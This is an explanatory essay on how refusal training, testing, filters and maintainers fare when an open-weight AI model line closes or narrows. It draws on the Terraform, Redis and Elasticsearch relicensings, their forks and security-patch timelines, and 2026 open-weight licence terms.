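# Safety work after an open-weight model line closes: forks, derivatives and open-core releases

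## Relicensing, forks and open-weight models

Some companies publish the source code of their software for anyone to use, change and pass on. Some AI developers similarly publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that turn an input into an output. Few of them have promised to continue. Developers call it relicensing when a company publishes later versions under different terms. The companies behind Terraform, Redis and Elasticsearch, three widely used pieces of infrastructure software, each moved later versions to stricter terms. Meta followed its downloadable Llama models with a closed line called Muse, but has since partly reversed course, as Chen reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). The usual motive for relicensing is money. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, points to vendors who own popular projects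 and face investors who want a better return.

Users who dislike the new terms can pay, leave, or take the last open version and maintain it themselves. For a database, that mostly means fixing bugs and patching security holes. For an AI model, there is also safety work to maintain. The developer trained the model to refuse some requests, tested where the refusals fail, measured what harm the model could help with and, usually, documented some of this. The question is what happens to that work once the developer stops publishing. Older cases from software are a useful comparison, though even the definitions don't fully carry over to AI models.

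### Why the last open version stays open

An open licence on one release does not guarantee that the next will be open. In *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, a lawyer's guide to the term, Mitchell (2023) distinguishes practices that people confuse. Going-forward relicensing puts new terms on new work. If version 1 came out under an open licence and version 2 under a strict one, the strict terms cover only what the company added or changed in version 2. Retroactive relicensing lets the holder of an old copy follow either the old licence or the new one. Users tend to fear that the owner will revoke the old licence and replace it, but Mitchell knew of no steward of an open licence who had done so.

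The Apache License 2.0, among the most common open licences, grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights. The MIT and BSD licences have no clause on revocation, and licensors can generally revoke a licence at will. Mitchell responds that open licences nearly always arise from contracts, which one side can't end at will, and that nobody could track down every copy on the web anyway. Mitchell wonders whether the second point still holds, because people now get software from a few central repositories. The same concern applies to model weights, which many people download from one site, Hugging Face.

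HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform, confirmed the general rule when it relicensed. Its *License FAQ* (2023) describes the change as "not retroactive", gives the final open release of each product, and tells users that they may keep those releases indefinitely on the original terms. HashiCorp would supply critical security patches for the old versions under the old licence until the end of 2023, and after that only under the new one. Users may therefore continue an old release themselves, but they have no right to further patches from anyone else.

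Not everyone can relicense a project. A permissive licence lets people reuse code on almost any terms, so contributors can put their next contribution under whatever terms they like. A copyleft licence requires people to pass on modified versions under the same terms, so only someone with rights in every contribution can change it. Companies get those rights by having contributors sign an agreement. LWN, a news site about free software, reported that the lawyer Richard Fontana called the result "asymmetry", because everyone gets the freedoms in the licence but one company also gets the freedom to go proprietary. The asymmetry is close to total for model weights, because one developer normally trains the model and outsiders contribute little to it directly, so the developer would need hardly anyone's consent.

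### Open source, source-available and open weights

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions a licence must meet to count as open source, and the Initiative, a non-profit, approves licences that meet them. The licence must let people modify the program and distribute the result, and it may not exclude any field of use, including business. The source code must come in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, so deliberately scrambled code doesn't qualify.

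A source-available licence lets people read the code but forbids some uses of it. HashiCorp chose the Business Source License, which allows nearly everything except hosting or embedding the software in a paid product that competes with HashiCorp's own. Each version becomes open source after four years at most. HashiCorp concedes that the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and it renamed its free editions from "open source" to "community" editions.

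The term "open-weight" describes what a developer publishes, and the licence can permit almost anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as open-weight if the public can download its parameters, and notes that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 carried a permissive open-source licence, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT.

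Many of the rest have custom terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people modify and redistribute the model, but requires them to follow an acceptable use policy and to begin the name of any model they build with it and distribute with "Llama". Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model lines, loosened their terms by moving from custom licences to ones that the Initiative approves, as Moming pointed out in *Output derivatives clause*, a message to the Initiative's licence-review mailing list.

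An Apache licence on the weights is not enough to make a model open source under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI. The definition requires the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, finds even this too lax, because he considers the training data to be a neural network's source code. A decent reply is that people who modify a model almost always start from its weights, which is far cheaper than retraining from scratch, so in practice the weights are the form they prefer to work with.

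Which side is right seems to depend on the safety work being done. A little further training on the weights can make the model refuse one more kind of request, but finding out where a bad behavior came from, or repeating the original safety training on a different model, requires data and code that an open-weight release normally lacks. The Open Source Initiative makes much the same complaint about open weights in general, that outsiders can fine-tune a model but can't retrace how it was made. This is the first point at which the comparison with software fails, because someone who copies the last open version of Terraform gets more or less the code that HashiCorp's own engineers were working on, while someone who copies the last open version of a model gets the weights and very little of what was used to produce them.

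The right to continue carries over to weights, though its legal strength depends on the licence. In practice it is very firm. Tse and colleagues describe open release as a one-way step, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't retroactively close an open one. The Apache licence grants its rights irrevocably, whereas the Llama 3.2 agreement doesn't use the word "irrevocable". Under that agreement, Meta may terminate the licence of anyone who breaches any of its terms, and that person must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. Anyone who continues a Llama model must therefore comply with the licence terms, but neither clause lets Meta terminate the licence merely because its strategy has changed.

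It is also unclear how far these licences are binding. Open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and copyright requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think that weights are less likely than code to qualify for copyright, though they know of no settled precedent. If they are right, people who continue a model face less risk from copyright claims, and a developer who wants to enforce acceptable-use rules has to rely on contract law.

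### Forks and derivatives

A fork is a separately run continuation of a project from its last open version. The standard examples are OpenTofu, Valkey and OpenSearch, which continue Terraform, Redis and Elasticsearch respectively. OpenSource Risk Experts' *Relicensing and the Right to Fork*, a consultancy's guide for software buyers, warns that a fork is "a project, not a free lunch". Being a project is the most important part of the definition. A fork has maintainers who decide what goes in, issues releases, and gives users some way to report faults.

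At OpenBao, a fork of HashiCorp's password-and-key store Vault, a user was able to report a trivial error publicly and get an answer. The user opened a ticket saying that the project's website was wrong about which Vault versions were still open. Someone replied that OpenBao started from an unreleased version, 1.14.9, and the user then worked out that the starting point was the last change before HashiCorp switched licences.

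A derivative is any model made by modifying published weights, whether or not anyone maintains it. The common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its Vietnamese or its answers to medical questions, or to remove its refusals. People often upload the result and do no further work on it, so most derivatives probably have no maintainers, no later releases and nobody to answer a ticket like the one at OpenBao. This is a judgement based on how people use model-sharing sites, not a count. Chae and colleagues measured what developers document about popular models, not whether anyone maintains them.

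The boundaries of these terms are a bit unclear. A model trained on another model's answers, but not built from its weights, is not a derivative in this sense, though it may pick up some of that model's habits, including its style of refusal. Meta's naming rule covers such models as well as derivatives. A derivative can also become a fork if a team adopts it and starts releasing corrected versions. The number of derivatives shows how much people reuse a model line, but a line could have thousands of them without a single fork.

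Forking a model is also harder than forking a program, because a software fork can make a lot of progress with people alone. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (2026), Kelkar quotes the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht, who says an open research community around AI models would need "people, data, and compute."

### Four parts of safety work

Safety work on a model takes several forms, and closing the model line affects each one differently, so a fork may inherit some of that work but not all of it.

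One part is behaviour trained into the model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. The result is stored in the weights, so every copy has it when downloaded. A fork inherits this behaviour without any extra work, but can also lose it by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken the safeguards.

A company that runs a model as an online service can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Some of the filtering may fall to a guard model, a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. None of these safeguards is part of the weights. A developer can publish a guard model too, but whoever hosts the main model has to choose to run it. Monitoring ends once the weights are released because, according to Tse and colleagues, developers can no longer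 see how people use them. A closure therefore takes no monitoring away from people who run the model on their own machines, since upstream (the original developer) never monitored their use. But they can lose the next version of any filter that upstream used to publish.

Testing comes in two forms. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model fail so that someone can fix the failures. A safety evaluation is a repeatable measurement of, for instance, how often the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, or whether it has dangerous capabilities. Both kinds of results apply to the version tested, so if someone fine-tunes the model, the old scores are evidence about the original rather than the new version.

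The last part consists of the people and the records. Somebody has to decide what the model should refuse, receive reports of failures and produce a corrected version. The records include test reports, notes on the training and the model card, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, limits and risks. Where records are thin, the people who build on a model can't tell which earlier system its safety behaviour came from, which Chae and colleagues call "hidden heritage".

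Even before a model line closes, fixes don't reach every user of its open weights. A company that hosts its own model can correct it for every user at once. A developer of open weights can only publish a corrected version, and as Tse and colleagues note, the fix works only where people downstream choose to adopt it. When the developer closes the line, it stops publishing these fixes, though some users were never adopting them.

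### Open core and the question of what upstream released

All of this depends on what the developer released, which is often a business decision. In an open-core strategy, a company releases part of a product openly and sells the rest or keeps it private. For example, a database company might give away the engine so that programmers adopt it, and charge for the access controls and audit logs that banks and hospitals need. If the company later closes the engine, a fork can continue the engine but not the audit logs, which were never open. AI developers do something comparable with whole models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes firms that keep their leading model closed and release its weights late, or release the weights of a previous or lightweight version. Meta's current arrangement looks similar. It published Muse Spark Open while keeping the more advanced Muse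 Wonder proprietary, as Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

An open release can include some safety features and leave out others. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces additional safety training for the open version, an evaluation against the company's own risk framework and a model card with detailed results. A future fork would start with the trained behaviour and some of the records. The announcement doesn't mention the data behind the safety training or any filters for people who host the model themselves, so developers who wanted those for a fork might have to build them.

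The three questions to answer about any closure are which of the four parts of safety work continue when upstream stops publishing, who continues them, and what upstream had already released. Trained refusals persist in every unmodified copy even if no one maintains the model, but safety work continues only if someone tests the model against attacks that didn't exist when upstream left and releases a new version when it fails.

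## What happened to people and security work when infrastructure software was relicensed

The closest evidence on whether anyone continues a developer's work after a closure comes from databases and infrastructure tools. Foster, of CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open-source communities, counted who wrote the code of Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis before and after each company changed its licence, and who wrote the code of their forks. Redis had a dozen experienced contributors from outside the company, and most of them left and continued working together on a fork. Elasticsearch and Terraform had almost none, so their forks had to find contributors another way.

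### Who wrote the code

For each project's main repository, Foster counted commits (saved batches of changes), lines added and lines deleted, grouped by contributors' employer, in the year before relicensing and the year after (only six months after for Redis, which had relicensed recently). Foster identified contributors' employers from GitHub profiles, company email addresses and LinkedIn, and sometimes by asking people in the project. Looking people up by hand is slow, so Foster did it only for those with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other four projects.

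The table below covers these regular contributors. The shares don't add up to 100% because people with only a few commits wrote the rest.

| Project and period | Regular contributors at the main company, and their share of added lines | Other regular contributors, and their share |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 67 at Elastic, 96% | 3, under 1% |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 at Amazon, 80% | 2, 7% |
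| Terraform, year before | 21 at HashiCorp, 93% | 2, under 1% |
| OpenTofu, first year | 10 at Spacelift, 55% | 21, 29% |
| Redis, year before | 6 at Redis, 80% | 12, 12% |
| Valkey, first six months | 13 at Amazon, 18% | 16, 60% |

Elastic changed its licence on 3 February 2021 and blamed Amazon, which was selling Elasticsearch as a hosted service. The change made almost no difference to who wrote the code, since Elastic's employees still wrote 96% of the new lines in the following year. In April Amazon launched OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch 7.10.2, which was still under the old licence.

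Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before it was relicensed later contributed to OpenSearch, and five of them worked for Amazon. Foster singles out two people, one who had left Elastic for Amazon in November 2020 and another who had already been writing a fair amount of Elasticsearch code for Amazon. Those two may have held much of the new team's knowledge of the inherited code. Amazon then added staff. In the last year before it handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, forty Amazon employees contributed regularly, and their share of added lines had dropped to 63%.

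Terraform was just as much a company product. In the year before HashiCorp relicensed it in August 2023, two people outside the company contributed regularly, adding 84 lines between them. There were also two regular outside contributors in the year after, one of whom *Licenses and Forking Data OpenUK Research* (Foster, posting as geekygirldawn, 2024) marks as a possible employee.

Terraform's users created the fork, OpenTofu. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had backed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, but only 31 people at 11 organisations made five or more commits to OpenTofu in its first year. (Foster dates the fork to both 25 August and 5 September 2023. The first seems to be the announcement, and the second is the day the code became public.) None of the 31 had contributed code to Terraform, a finding that Foster (2026) repeats in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and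 Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. Some may well have known Terraform from years of using it, which is useful experience but not the same as knowing its internals.

The newcomers coped, and by April 2024 they had released a security feature that encrypts the files in which the tool records what it manages. *Two million and three things to celebrate in the OpenTofu community*, a Spacelift company post, gives that date and describes the staffing. Spacelift first lent the project two full-time engineers, then moved to engineers dedicated to OpenTofu. After the first year it hired Martin Atkins, who had written several of the components OpenTofu is built on. The fork eventually got someone with deep knowledge of the inherited code because a company paid for it.

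OpenTofu has been a Linux Foundation project from the start. When the Linux Foundation announced it, a Spacelift executive promised that it would not serve "the interests of any individual company". As Foster argues, foundation ownership makes another relicensing unlikely because no single company controls the project. But a foundation doesn't supply the engineers. Spacelift's employees wrote over half of OpenTofu's new code in the first year, and Spacelift still pays the technical lead. If Spacelift lost interest, maintenance might suffer even though the licence would be safe.

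### Redis and the people who left

Redis is the case where expertise did move. In the year before the licence change, twelve outsiders made 54% of all commits and six employees made 28%. The employees' larger share of added lines came from a few very large changes. The outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. (Foster's discussion mentions employees of twelve other companies, but the data show twelve people.) The company had promised in 2018 that Redis would always stay under its BSD licence, according to CHAOSS's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025). It dropped that licence on 20 March 2024, and in the next six months no outsider made five or more commits.

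Valkey launched eight days later as a Linux Foundation project, with public support from the contributors' employers. Of its first 29 regular contributors, 18 had worked on Redis. The table overstates the remaining companies' activity, because two formatting changes by Google employees account for nearly half of the lines in the last cell.

After a year, Valkey had 52 regular contributors at 13 companies, according to Foster, and 22 of them had worked on Redis. These veterans had stayed, but they went from a clear majority to a minority in six months as others joined. A few of them still did much of the work. *Community Erosion Post License Change*, a blog post by the database company Percona, names Zhu Binbin of Tencent, Madelyn Olson of Amazon and Victor Soderqvist of Ericsson, who made 622 commits to Valkey between them.

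A second study, *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026), found less disruption. It compared the year before relicensing with the year after for Schema Registry, Kibana, MongoDB and Terraform, grouping contributors as core, regular or occasional and separating employees from outsiders. Overall activity stayed level or fell slightly, and employees made most of the commits before and after. There was no mass exodus of outside core contributors. Some core contributors did less and some inactive people became active, and the paper suggests that relicensing may stall a community's growth.

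This doesn't contradict the Redis figures, because Redis isn't one of the four projects, and Terraform had hardly any contributors outside the company who could leave. Together, the two studies suggest that a relicensed project usually keeps its workforce because most of its contributors are company employees, which benefits customers who stay but doesn't help a fork.

Neither study measures security work. Foster concedes that commits don't capture planning, architecture or community work. Commits also omit most of what a security team does, such as reading private reports, judging how bad a flaw is and agreeing on a date to publish the fix. Tracing how a particular flaw was handled is a better way to see whether that work carried over.

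### Who hears about a flaw first

People who find a serious flaw normally tell the maintainers privately, so that a fix is ready before attackers learn of it. After a split, there are two sets of maintainers. Redis takes reports through HackerOne, a service that handles them for companies, while Valkey's team has a private mailing list. Valkey's *Security*, the policy for one of its tools, says the team may notify vendors before it releases a public fix. A company that sells hosted Valkey may therefore learn of a flaw before people who run their own copies.

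A researcher who finds a flaw in code that both projects share has to report it to both, or trust one to tell the other. Passing on such reports may be difficult for projects whose backers compete for the same customers.

The scripting flaw of October 2025, CVE-2025-49844, is a good test because it was much older than the fork, so Valkey had inherited it. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a known flaw.) Its age comes from the headline of Security Affairs' *Redis patches 13-Year-Old Lua flaw enabling Remote Code Execution*. Redis and Valkey both let users run small programs in the Lua language. A logged-in user could write a script that made the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, free memory the program was still using. With some skill, the user could then run their own code on the server.

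Researchers at the security company Wiz reported the flaw to Redis on 16 May 2025, through the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) shows that its CVE identifier was reserved on 11 June. Redis published its advisory and fixes on 3 October, twenty weeks after the report.

Valkey's *Lua Use-After-Free may lead to remote code execution* (2025), published on the same day, lists fixed releases in all three Valkey version lines and credits the same researchers. A patch file from Debian (2025), a Linux distribution, shows that Valkey's fix was committed at 06:32 on the US west coast, about six hours before the public record of the flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025), went up. The code may have become public a little after the commit, but diagnosing, repairing and testing a flaw like this across three version lines takes longer than a morning, which suggests that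 Valkey prepared the fix in private. The commit's title, "Merge commit from fork", also points to this, since GitHub normally produces that title when maintainers merge a fix from a private copy.

So somebody warned Valkey's maintainers in advance, though Valkey's advisory doesn't record who or when. It might have been Redis, Wiz, or the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest and is also credited in the advisory. A warning from Redis would mean that the two teams cooperate on security despite the fork, while a warning from the researchers would mean that Valkey depended on their goodwill. Madelyn Olson, one of the veterans who had come over from Redis, committed Valkey's fix.

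The public advisories were less consistent. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Redis as the only affected product, so a Valkey user who relied on it would have seen no reason to update. Redis fixed three other Lua flaws at the same time, and Valkey had inherited those too. runZero's *Latest Valkey vulnerabilities* notes that Valkey wrote its own advisory for only one of the four, though its release notes list them all.

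### How the fixes reached users

The bigger delays came after both projects had published their fixes. Most people get such software from a Linux distribution or rent it from a cloud company, which then had to pass the fix on. Debian patched its Valkey package on 7 October. Aiven, which hosts both databases, required the fixed version of Valkey from 8 October, according to its *CVE-2025-49844*. Google Cloud told Valkey customers about the flaw on 21 October and expected to finish patching by 6 November, according to its *Security bulletins* (2025). It rated the risk as low because its servers aren't exposed to the internet by default.

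The clearest comparison is within a single distributor, Ubuntu. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) lists fixes for Redis on 15 October, for a smaller Redis fork called Redict on 16 October, and for Valkey on 26 November. Valkey users on Ubuntu waited six weeks longer than Redis users for a fix that both projects had released on the same day. The reason may be routine package scheduling at Ubuntu, but a fork's users can still get a fix late even when the fork releases it on time.

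Staying with the original company did not guarantee security either. Redis corrected its own notice, *Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2025), on 27 and 30 October because it had listed the wrong version of its paid software as fixed. Some paying customers will have installed the version they were told to install and stayed exposed for more than three weeks.

By 2026 the two projects were recording shared flaws in increasingly different ways. In July researchers announced on X that they had used an AI model, Kimi K3, to find flaws in Redis, 19 of which they said were previously unknown. They hadn't told Redis. Means (2026) replied for the company in *Security update* that the public material documented three flaws, all of which other researchers had already reported through its bounty programme. Redis hurried out open-source fixes for two of them.

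One of those two flaws was a memory error in a feature called streams. Valkey (2026) fixed what appears to be the same error on 21 July, and according to Wiz, Redis began fixing its older versions two days later. But Valkey's fix credits its own reporters and lists the error as CVE-2026-63639, while the Redis flaw is CVE-2026-66373.

Having two numbers for one flaw causes trouble because security teams search by number. Red Hat (2026) listed both when it updated its Valkey package on 8 September. Debian's *CVE-2026-63639* shows the Valkey package in the stable release still vulnerable that month, with a note reminding staff to check Redis and Redict as well. Somebody at every distributor has to remember that these programs are related, and that gets harder each year as the code diverges. Keeping flaws quiet while two teams prepare a fix will also get harder if anyone with an AI model can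 find and post them the same day.

Licences also make it harder for forks to reuse fixes. Once HashiCorp stopped patching Terraform under the old licence, OpenTofu's developers had to write their own fixes. Redis now offers its code under a choice of licences that include a copyleft one, and Valkey's developers can't copy that code and release it under their own permissive licence. This hardly matters for a flaw like the Lua one, because the repair is short and a competent programmer can write it afresh once somebody has explained the problem. The fork's developers need that explanation, preferably before the flaw becomes public.

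### Forks that miss patches

Valkey is close to the best case. Most forks have no security team, and nobody warns them about vulnerabilities. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) looked for flaws fixed in one copy of a program but not in others.

The usual tools miss flaws in forks because their databases list only the faulty commits in the original repository. When a fork's developers add commits on top of the faulty code, those commits get new identifiers that aren't in the database, so a scan doesn't flag them. Lefeuvre and colleagues instead used an archive that combines the histories of public code from many sites. They started from the commit that introduced each flaw, followed every branch forward, and marked each later commit as vulnerable until they reached the fix.

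The study began with 7,162 repositories and found 2.2 million forks with at least one suspect commit of their own. In 1.7 million of these, the newest version still seemed to lack a fix. Most of these forks are probably personal copies that nobody uses, which would make the problem smaller than that number suggests. Only 1,364 had more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and more than ten forks of their own.

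After more filtering, the researchers checked 195 cases by hand, each a serious flaw in one fork. The patch was missing in 135 of them (69%). That percentage measures how often the method's alarms were right, not the share of forks that miss patches. More than half of the cases (100) came from a single fork. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

The researchers wrote to the maintainers of nearly all the affected forks and got answers on 13 cases. The maintainers confirmed the flaw in nine and showed that the other four were false alarms. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others agreed that their fork was vulnerable but said they lacked the resources to do anything about it. One fork in the study, PANDA, split from the emulator QEMU more than a decade ago and has rarely taken changes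 from it since, so it still has flaws from before the split.

Cryptocurrencies also offer evidence, because many began as copies of Bitcoin's code and attacking them can be profitable. *BlockScope* (2022) traces 110 flaws in forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Many were already in the code when it was first copied, while others arrived later, when developers copied faulty new code from upstream without the fix for it, as happened at Dogecoin. Taking updates from upstream can therefore make a fork less safe if nobody reads them carefully. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) follows patches for a Bitcoin flaw that let attackers interfere with the delivery of transactions. Dash and Dogecoin took about three months to adopt them. Some other currencies, worth billions of dollars, adopted Bitcoin patches only months or years after the flaws became public.

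These forks show what happens by default when nobody has the job of watching upstream. None of them came from a relicensing, so they aren't evidence of its effects. Valkey did better because companies that sell it pay people to watch upstream, and because several of those people already knew the code.

The comparison with AI models is weakest on patching. Lefeuvre and colleagues can tell whether a fork has a patch by looking at its history, and the patch is a few lines of text that fit any copy whose surrounding code hasn't changed too much. Model weights have no history of that kind. If a developer retrains a model to resist a new jailbreak, people who have fine-tuned the old weights can't just add the difference between the old and new weights to their own and assume that it works. They would have to test the model, and might have to repeat the training.

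### The returns to open licences

Two of the three companies later partly reversed their relicensing. Elastic added the AGPL, a copyleft licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, on 29 August 2024, and Redis did the same on 1 May 2025. Elastic also kept its stricter licences, and users now choose between those and the AGPL. Foster's chronology of March 2026 lists no such reversal for Terraform.

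Foster's first study cites the analyst firm RedMonk, which looked at several companies that had moved to stricter licences and found no evidence that the change had improved their financial results. The lack of financial benefit may be why the companies came back to open source, but RedMonk's finding doesn't prove it, and they may have had other reasons.

The forks continued after the originals reopened. Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation less than three weeks after Elastic announced its return to open source. Valkey released version 9.1, with fixes for three more security flaws, in May 2026, a year after Redis's return. Foster finds that people use both the originals and the forks, and that the originals have lost some users, more so where the fork began in a foundation. This evidence comes from counts of stars and copies on GitHub, which indicate use only roughly and don't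 measure quality.

The forks have practical reasons not to merge again. The AGPL obliges anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish their changes, which the old Apache and BSD licences did not. Companies that sell hosted databases tend to dislike that requirement. By then the forks also had their own staff and release schedules, and a governance structure that the original company couldn't overrule. It is harder to say whether outside contributors went back. In 2024 Foster thought it too early to judge for Elasticsearch, which had one regular outside contributor in the year before its return.

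As with infrastructure software, an AI developer that closes a model line and later reopens it probably won't win back everyone who has invested in an alternative. If those people were doing safety work on the old models, that work may stay with the alternative, and two groups will then be testing related models separately.

### When expertise moved

Redis was the only case in which experienced contributors moved to the fork as a group. Outsiders had been doing much of the daily work before the split, and their employers were willing to keep paying them. OpenSearch retained a little expertise through people who already worked for Amazon. OpenTofu started with no expertise from Terraform's contributors, so its backers had to learn the code and later hire people to work on it. In all three cases, most of the work was paid for by backers with a commercial reason to keep the software maintained.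 The two forks that began in a foundation drew on staff from more employers than the one Amazon owned, although with only three cases this could easily be chance.

A model line has few outside contributors, so it is more like Terraform than Redis, and a fork of one would have to do what OpenTofu did. That is likely to be harder with a model. OpenTofu's engineers could read the code to work out why it behaved as it did, but people who take over a set of weights can only run tests and partly examine the inside of the network.

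All of this evidence also comes from forks that survived. Foster counts about 18 projects that vendors have moved to non-open licences since 2018, and could find only five sustained forks, all of which followed licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. MongoDB's change in 2018, which set off the recent wave, led to no fork. Lefeuvre and colleagues had good reasons to exclude archived forks and those without recent activity from their audit, but doing so meant that they too left out abandoned forks.

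Nobody seems to have tracked the forks that were announced and then abandoned, or counted the users who stayed on an old version because no fork appeared. Those users got no new patches unless the company chose to supply them. The presence of 18 veterans among Valkey's first 29 contributors fairly describes one successful fork, but it is very weak evidence of how likely the next fork is to succeed. A closed model line with no rich customers behind it might well end up among the unstudied cases.

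## Which open-weight model lines closed, narrowed or reopened

Llama is the best-known model line to have closed. No team seems to have taken it over and kept releasing corrected versions, as users of Redis and Terraform did with that software. People who wanted something newer could more easily download another company's model. Meta has since published open weights again under a different name. Several Chinese developers still publish weights but now want large hosting companies to pay.

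### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 and Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had raised some of Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing specialised versions that it never released. The downloadable version did worse.

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a closed model and a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On 9 July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged businesses for one of its models, according to Quartz (2026).

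Meta resumed open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a set of test results, calls it Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier, and its first under the Apache licence. The small model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single data-centre chip. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, here the proprietary Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

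Meta kept that promise on 15 October, three days after introducing a stronger proprietary model, Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, has 816 billion parameters, about 27 times as many as Glimmer.

Meta has not resumed the Llama line. Its developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4, but the newer models there are all called Muse. Someone who built a product on Llama 4 can move to Glimmer or Muse Spark Open, but these are different models, not corrected versions of Llama 4, so somebody has to test their refusals and weaknesses from the beginning.

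### How a model line can close or narrow

A developer can stop releasing open weights, as Meta did between April 2025 and August 2026. Users keep the last open version but get no newer one. This most closely resembles what HashiCorp did with Terraform, except that HashiCorp still let people read and use its new code, while Meta's new model was available only as a service for months.

More often, a developer keeps publishing weights but holds back its best model. Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.7-Max was proprietary, VentureBeat reported. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open model of that class, but in mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported that month. Meta's open model, Glimmer, scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability in August, while its closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57.

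Sometimes a developer releases its flagship model but keeps some features for the hosted version. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max takes only text and must reason at length before every answer, according to Qwen's model card. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without that reasoning and has built-in tools. Safety test results from the hosted version's image inputs, or from answers it gives without reasoning, therefore don't apply to the downloadable version.

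A developer can also delay releasing the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Interconnected, a blog about technology and China. Meta waited about two months to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. A short delay brings in some exclusive revenue and lets the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still intervene. By the time the Muse Spark 1.2 weights came out, Meta had moved on to version 1.3. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, states that the two versions share a base model. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to keep looking for flaws in that base model, but nothing obliges it to publish corrected weights when it finds flaws.

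Finally, a developer can keep the weights downloadable but require a contract from the companies most able to host them. Developers of four model lines adopted such terms between April and October 2026.

### What the new licences require

The table lists the main terms. The terms for M3, Qwen3.8-Max and V4-Pro come from Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese comparison whose title means roughly "Open-source models no longer want everyone using them for free". Those for Muse Spark Open come from Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026). The terms for the other three come from their licences.

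| Model and month (2026) | Who needs a separate agreement | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, April | Anyone using it commercially | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3, June | Anyone whose product earns over $20 million a year | The product's own |
| Kimi K3, July | Hosting companies with over $20 million in any 12 months | Everything the company and its affiliates earn |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August | Hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants with over $50 million in any 12 months | Everything the company and its affiliates earn |
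| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August | All hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants | No threshold |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August | Nobody | None |
| Muse Spark Open, October | Hosting companies with over $20 million in 12 months | The company's gross revenue |

Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* targets companies that sell "Model as a Service", which lets customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. This definition excludes companies that build K3 into one feature of an app or only relay requests to someone else's servers. Internal use is free for companies of any size. When K3's weights came out, Willison (2026) noted that the previous model, Kimi K2, had only required very large products to display the model's name.

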